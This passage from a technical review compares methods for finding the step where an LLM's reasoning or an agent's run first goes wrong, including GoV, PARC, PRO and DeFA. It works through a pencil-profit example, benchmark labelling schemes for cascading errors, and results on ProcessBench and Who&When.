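Each method scores higher with two models, and the averages are 38.2 for PARC and 37.1 for GoV. PARC trailed GoV on GSM8K but caught up here, which suggests that premise extraction doesn't break down outside tidy mathematics. However, both methods did badly, and planted errors may behave differently from natural ones.

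### Splitting the work, or doing more of it

GoV's lead over the holistic check may also come from its verifier generating more text. On the GSM8K solutions, the holistic check with Qwen2.5-32B averaged about 105 output tokens per solution, while GoV averaged 522. GoV used roughly as many tokens on each paragraph as the holistic check used on the entire solution. Checking 400 solutions cost $0.36 with GoV and $0.10 with the holistic check.

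Majority voting also generates more text, and it raised Qwen2.5-32B's score on MATH by less than four points. However, eight short reviews may all skip the same calculation, whereas one long review has room to do it. In a 2024 test by Zheng and colleagues, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini, which works at length before it answers, scored 88.9 on MATH with a single holistic check. GoV's best score there was 75.2, with ordinary models. Reasoning at length has since helped much smaller verifiers too, including the one in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*. A fair test of GoV would give a reasoning model the same total number of tokens for a holistic check as for separate checks of each paragraph.

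The best context may also depend on the solution's length. ProcessBench solutions average fewer than nine paragraphs, so checking a step against all the earlier ones takes little compute. In QwQ-32B's 456-node traces, a premise-only check would skip nearly all the earlier text. PARC as a whole wouldn't reduce reading much, though, because its premise finder rereads that text at every step. Avoiding that rereading would require a model that cites its premises as it writes, or a finder that extracts them all in one pass.

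## Tracing a visible error back to the step that caused it

Someone who sees the wrong profit of $23 wants to know which steps to fix. With a premise graph and a verdict on each step, this is a short search. Start at the wrong answer, follow the links back to its premises and then to theirs, and collect every step that fails its own tests. A program can also build these lists while moving forward through the chain. If R(k) is the set of native errors behind step k, then

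R(k) = the union of R(j) over all premises j of step k, plus k itself if step k fails its tests.

For the pencil chain, this gives R(1) = {1}, R(2) = {}, R(3) = {1}, R(4) = {1, 4} and R(5) = {1, 4}. The set for step 4 includes the miscount in step 1, which step 4's label of "native error" does not show.

The wrong profit therefore comes from two steps, and repairing only one isn't enough. In this table, repairing a step means correcting it and carrying the new value forward, while the other steps keep any mistakes of their own.

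| Steps repaired | Profit | Amount too high |
|---|---|---|
| none | $23 | $11 |
| step 1 only | $22 | $10 |
| step 4 only | $13 | $1 |
| steps 1 and 4 | $12 | $0 |

Two mistakes can also cancel out. If step 4 had read "49 − 36 = $12", the profit would have been right by luck. Correcting only the pencil count would then give $11, and correcting only the subtraction $13. So a step can be faulty even if correcting it alone makes the final answer wrong.

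The trace's accuracy depends on the verifier's verdicts. If the verifier accepts the miscount in step 1, the search returns only step 4.

### When the first rejected step isn't the origin

*The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* is about verifiers missing the step that caused an error. A bad step can look reasonable given the steps before it, so a verifier that reads forward may accept it and reject a later one instead.

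The paper's example is a medical question about what mainly damages the insulin-producing cells of a 10-year-old boy with type 1 diabetes. Step 2 of the reasoning commits to a cause without support. Steps 3 and 4 give correct facts about the immune system. Step 5 then mentions "furosemide-producing beta cells", although beta cells produce insulin and furosemide is a drug that increases urination. GoV accepted the first four steps and named step 5 as the first error, but the annotated first error is step 2.

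The wrong drug name looks like a second native error, since nothing in the paper's account of step 2 would lead to it. If so, GoV missed one mistake and found another. That still counts as a wrong location, but it differs from a single mistake that only becomes visible later.

A perfect verifier wouldn't have either problem. If a step follows from the question and the earlier steps, and those are all right, then the step is right too. So the first mistake can't follow from what came before it, and a perfect forward check would always reject it. The gap between an error's origin and the first rejection exists because real verifiers sometimes judge whether a step is plausible instead of whether it follows.

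### How PRO searches for the source

The paper's method, Progression-aware Reasoning Origin (PRO), uses later steps as evidence about earlier ones. It needs no training and works on blocks, which can be single steps or paragraphs.

1. The verifier makes an incoming check of each block, asking whether the question and the accepted earlier blocks support it. It also makes an outgoing check, asking whether the block is a sound basis for the next one. The last block passes the outgoing check automatically.
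2. If a block passes the incoming check but fails the outgoing one, PRO calls this a mismatch. It splits the block and its successor into smaller units and checks again. If the inconsistency disappears, the block passes.
3. The first block to fail the incoming check, or to remain inconsistent after this closer look, becomes the detected position. If there is none, PRO accepts the chain.
4. Otherwise, a model reads the full chain and lists the most likely sources of the error. PRO adds the detected position if the model left it out, and keeps at most five candidates.
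5. A model rewrites each candidate block in light of the question and the blocks before it. The verifier then repeats the incoming and outgoing checks on the new version.
6. A model picks the source from the candidates, given their order, the detected position, the full chain and the results of the rewrites. If its reply isn't a valid candidate, PRO returns the detected position.

The paper proves two theorems about the first stage. The first is that the earliest position flagged using both checks is never later than the earliest flagged using the incoming check alone, and is sometimes earlier. The "never later" part follows from the definitions, because using both checks can only add positions to the flagged set, and adding members to a set can't raise its minimum.

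The second theorem is that no rule based only on incoming checks can always recover the position identified by combining incoming and outgoing checks. The proof uses two chains in which every incoming check passes. One has an outgoing failure at its first block and the other has none, so a rule based only on incoming results gives the same answer for both.

Neither theorem shows that the earlier position is closer to the source of the error, and the paper acknowledges that the theorems don't identify that source. The chains in the proofs also raise a doubt, because if every block passes a reliable incoming check, the chain contains no mistake and a failed outgoing check in it is a false alarm.

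### What the outgoing check can detect

Suppose step 1 of the pencil chain had correctly given 96 pencils. Step 2 gives the cost of the boxes, which doesn't depend on the number of pencils. Taken literally, the outgoing check would still fail, because step 2 isn't based on step 1. The closer look in the second stage may clear this false alarm, but it requires another call and adds another chance of a wrong verdict.

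The check also can't show which of two neighbouring steps contains the error. Revenue of $49 doesn't lead to a profit of $23, so step 3 fails its outgoing check against step 4. If the closer look confirms the inconsistency, PRO flags step 3, although its arithmetic is right and the bad subtraction is in step 4. The later stages then have to attribute the error to step 4.

A more basic limitation is that the outgoing check cannot detect an error that later steps carry forward consistently. The calculation 98 × 0.50 = $49 is consistent with the count of 98 pencils, so the check can expose the miscount only if the next step departs from it, for example by using 96. In the diabetes example, the annotated source is step 2 and the visible mistake is step 5, so the outgoing check on step 2 never reaches the mistake. PRO could find the source there only through its list of candidates.

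A premise graph could replace "the next block" with the current step's children, which are the steps that use it. PRO doesn't do this, but if it did, the verifier would presumably compare step 1 with step 3 and skip the unrelated cost in step 2. It would also need step 3's other premises, because revenue alone doesn't determine profit.

With all those premises included, however, the check is the same as the ordinary consistency check on the child. The graph would add new evidence only when a step has several children. If three later steps all use 96 pencils and step 1 has 98, the miscount is probably in step 1. If two use 98 and one uses 89, the 89 is probably a copying error. Short mathematical chains would rarely provide this kind of evidence because their graphs are so narrow.

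### What a rewrite can show

PRO rewrites a suspected step by replacing one block, and checks only whether the new block fits its surroundings. It doesn't carry the new value through to the answer, so it isn't a direct test of whether the step caused the problem.

This can mislead in both directions. If the candidate was already correct, a faithful rewrite is also correct and should pass. If the candidate is the source of the error, the rewrite may conflict with later steps that still use the old mistake. Suppose the pencil chain gave the cost first, then the count of 98, then the revenue. Rewriting the count as 96 puts it directly before "98 × 0.50 = $49", and the outgoing check should fail. The final ranking doesn't depend on the rewrite alone, so the model may still choose the right step.

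A better test would be to correct the step, recompute every step that depends on it, and compare the answers. For arithmetic, a program could do this by following the premise links. For ordinary prose, a model has to rewrite the later steps, and it may fix other mistakes or make new ones. The test then measures the combined effect of the correction and the second attempt.

### PRO's results

The main comparison uses the GSM8K part of ProcessBench. An appendix mentions the MATH and Olympiad parts too, but the percentages fit GSM8K's 193 fault-free and 207 faulty solutions. The paper gives PRO's two accuracies, from which these F1 scores follow:

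| Model | PRO: correct accuracy | PRO: error accuracy | PRO: F1 | GoV: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 94.3 | 68.1 | 79.1 | 79.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 90.7 | 76.8 | 83.2 | 82.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 95.3 | 80.7 | 87.4 | 86.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.8 | 70.5 | 80.1 | 79.1 |

PRO scores about a point higher than GoV with Qwen2.5-72B and Llama, half a point higher with DeepSeek, and slightly lower with Qwen2.5-32B. These differences come from very few solutions. With DeepSeek, PRO located two more errors than GoV. With Qwen2.5-72B, it located 12 more errors but wrongly rejected 13 more fault-free solutions.

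PRO also needs many more calls. For a chain of five blocks, it may need about 25, not counting closer looks at mismatches, while GoV needs at most five. With a chain that short, the shortlist of five candidates would include every block, so the last stage amounts to a holistic judgement with extra notes.

On the medical chains, PRO's F1 scores are 51.2, 50.0, 45.3 and 41.3 for the four models in the same order. They average 47.0, about nine points above PARC and ten above GoV. But PRO also rejected more fault-free chains than either method with every model, including just over half of them with DeepSeek. Trading accuracy on fault-free chains for error accuracy raises F1 here because error accuracy was so low to begin with. Half of the 450 chains are faulty, so the plain average of the two accuracies is the share of chains each method judged correctly. That share is 53.3% for both PRO and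 PARC and 51.6% for GoV, compared with 50% for accepting every chain.

The gain is clearer on the number triangles. With Llama 3.3 70B, PRO scored slightly below GoV on a single addition (98.4 vs. 99.4) but well above it on 28 additions (56.5 vs. 46.6). The paper's explanation is that errors in a longer chain can become visible further from where they began. In this task, though, the verifier can check each sum on its own, so a longer triangle may just give the first pass more chances to stop at the wrong sum, a mistake that the ranking stage can then correct.

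The researchers also removed parts of PRO, using Qwen2.5-32B on ProcessBench. The correct accuracies below follow from the other two columns.

| Version | Error accuracy | F1 | Implied correct accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full PRO | 68.1 | 79.1 | 94.3 |
| No outgoing check | 58.9 | 69.3 | 84.0 |
| No closer look at mismatches | 50.7 | 64.5 | 88.6 |
| No candidate ranking | 44.9 | 57.8 | 80.9 |
| None of the three | 56.3 | 68.6 | 88.0 |

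Without ranking, the outgoing check and the closer look lower the score to 11 points below that of the version with none of the three parts. The outgoing check seems useful only as a hint for the model that chooses the source. The stripped-down version also scores far below GoV, which also checks forward. Much of what the extra stages do, then, is make up for a weaker forward check.

The last column doesn't fit the published algorithm. Ranking begins only after PRO has classified a chain as faulty, and it can't change that classification. Removing ranking should therefore leave correct accuracy unchanged, but it falls from 94.3% to 80.9%. Something else must have differed between the versions, so it's uncertain how much each part contributes.

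### Labels for errors that cascade

Benchmark designers face a related choice about how to label a step that inherits its mistake from an earlier one. *LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives such steps their own category. It tests data-analysis agents, which are language models that write and run code, on 68 tasks built from public notebooks. Each task is a long series of requests. There are 2,225 requests across all the tasks, and on average a request depends on results from as far back as 11 turns.

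A wrong turn is a "cascade error" if the agent handled the current request correctly but used a wrong result from an earlier one. The annotation prompt sets three conditions:

- The current turn contains no obvious new mistake.
- It actually uses the faulty earlier result.
- Correcting that result would probably make the current answer right, or nearly right.

The third condition tests whether a step would be correct if the earlier error were fixed, and it separates steps 3 and 4 of the pencil chain. With the right pencil count, step 3 gives the right revenue, so it is a cascade error. Step 4 subtracts wrongly even with the right revenue, so it has a new mistake as well as an inherited one. For such steps, the prompt makes the new mistake the primary label and adds "cascade error" to a second list, along with the number of the earlier turn. This keeps the information that PARC's single label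 loses.

OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, produced the labels by comparing the agents' code with reference solutions for 3,207 wrong turns. As described, Codex judged what a repair would do without making the repair or rerunning the code. Three people labelled 200 of the cases without seeing Codex's answers and agreed with 81.5% of its primary labels. On another 200 cases, where they saw its answers, agreement was 89%.

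Failures to handle earlier context made up 52% to 69% of each model's wrong turns, with GPT-5.4 at the low end and Kimi-K2.6 at the high end. Cascade errors were the most common type of these failures. Xu and colleagues also cleared GPT-5.4's stored variables once during each task while keeping the conversation. Accuracy on later turns rose slightly in tasks that had been going badly or moderately well, but fell sharply in tasks that had been going well.

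They interpret this as a trade-off between removing corrupted results and losing good ones. That is plausible, but they grouped the tasks by their earlier scores and then compared those same scores with the new run. Unusually low scores tend to rise on any second attempt and unusually high ones tend to fall, so chance explains part of the pattern.

*AudioProcessBench* labels a propagated step with the error type of its root cause and has no separate category for inherited errors. If a step inherits from several mistakes, the annotation prompt instructs the annotator to choose the "lowest-layer" cause in an order of precedence, although the printed prompt specifies only that errors about time outrank errors of reasoning. A step gets one label, and the annotation doesn't record the step where the mistake began.

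| Case | *LongDS-Bench* | *AudioProcessBench* |
|---|---|---|
| Inherits a mistake, adds none | cascade error | type of the original mistake |
| Inherits a mistake and adds one | new mistake first, cascade also listed | one type only |
| Source recorded | number of the earlier turn | type only |
| False claim that nothing later uses | wrong, if it makes that turn's answer wrong | correct, unless it is in the final answer |

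The last row reflects another rule in the audio prompt. A false claim counts as an error only if a later step leading to the answer relies on it, or if it appears in the answer. The annotator therefore has to trace a mistake forward before deciding whether to label it. Under PARC, the same claim would be a native error whether or not a later step used it.

The totals are also affected when later steps inherit the error type of the step that misled them. False claims about whether a sound is present make up 32% of the wrong steps in the audio benchmark, and reasoning errors make up 9%. If a model falsely reports a dog's bark and relies on it in three later steps, that one mistake adds four to the count of false claims about sounds. The totals measure how much of the reasoning each type of mistake affects, but not how often models make it.

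### Finding the decisive step in agent traces

Agent logs pose the same problem on a larger scale, since one agent may misread a web page and another may use the result many steps later. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark in which a method must name the agent responsible for a failure and the decisive step. According to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026), the benchmark's 184 failed runs came from two agent systems using GPT-4o.

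Researchers define the decisive step differently. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* defines it as the earliest wrong action that contributed to the failure. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the earliest wrong step whose correction would make the run succeed. *FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) allows for several steps by defining a decisive set, the smallest set of steps whose correction would give the expected result.

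For the wrong profit in the pencil chain, the first definition gives step 1. The second gives no step if the other mistakes stay in place, because correcting only step 1 or only step 4 does not fix the profit. The third gives steps 1 and 4 together, which matches the backward trace.

However, Rafi and colleagues let later steps adapt to a correction. If the model rewrites step 4 after the pencil count changes, it may get the subtraction right, in which case step 1 alone would be decisive. Their formula also accepts any replacement that leads to the right result. Writing "The profit is $12" in step 4 would qualify, although it doesn't follow from the stated revenue. To work as intended, the definition must require that a corrected step follow from its premises and that the other steps keep their own mistakes. In practice, Rafi and colleagues focus on single steps, because the benchmark's answers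 name only one step.

Both new methods trace dependencies. FALAT labels how pairs of suspicious steps are related, for example whether the later step builds on the earlier one, introduces a new deviation or corrects an old one. It can then rule out steps that only carry an earlier error, were corrected by a later step or never affected the result. DeFA links requests to their results, and pieces of information to the steps that use them. It follows these links in both directions from each suspicious step, and a model then chooses among the steps DeFA has found.

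In one run, an agent had to count the films shared by two rankings. Step 12 retrieved a table, step 16 compared the rankings but left out the film *Demon Slayer*, and step 19 reported five shared films instead of six. The table contained the film, so DeFA traced the error to step 16. In PARC's terms, step 12 is correct, step 16 is a native error and step 19 is a propagated one.

This table gives the percentage of Who&When runs in which each method named the right agent or step, using GLM-5.2.

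| Method | Right agent | Exact step | Within one step | Within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log in one call | 62.5 | 17.9 | 46.7 | 68.5 |
| One step at a time, stopping at the first mistake | 46.7 | 27.2 | 41.3 | 60.9 |
| ErrorProbe, the best earlier method on exact steps | 59.8 | 43.5 | 51.6 | 65.2 |
| DeFA | 72.3 | 52.7 | 57.1 | 71.7 |

DeFA found the exact step in 97 runs and ErrorProbe in 80. With two other models, DeFA beat the best competing method by 7.6 and 9.8 points. Deng and colleagues report that removing the propagation links lowered accuracy even when the candidates stayed the same, so the links seem to help the model choose among candidates as well as find them.

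The single-call judge named the right agent far more often than the step-by-step judge but the exact step less often, so the choice of measure affects which judge looks better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that agent accuracy and step accuracy need not rise or fall together, since an agent may act many times in one run. The single-call judge also missed by exactly one step in 29% of runs, and some of those misses may be miscounted steps rather than wrong diagnoses. If answers within three steps of the correct one are accepted, DeFA's lead over the single-call judge shrinks to about three points.

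FALAT's best result on the benchmark's automatically built agent systems is 46.0%, compared with 37.3% for an earlier method, CHIEF, using the same model. On the hand-built systems, FALAT's best result is 29.1%, compared with 17.0% for CHIEF. Deng and colleagues pooled the two groups and used other models, so their figures don't show which of the two methods is better.

DeFA found the exact step 76% to 80% of the time on 300 runs from Who&When Pro, a benchmark whose creators planted the errors. The best competing methods reached about 72%. As with PERL, planted errors may be easier to locate than natural ones, but the two sets of runs also differ in other ways.

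The reference answers for natural failures are also less certain. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes labels for the decisive step as costly and often ambiguous, because choosing that step can take considerable expertise. When a run has two independent origins of failure, a method that names one scores zero if the annotator chose the other.
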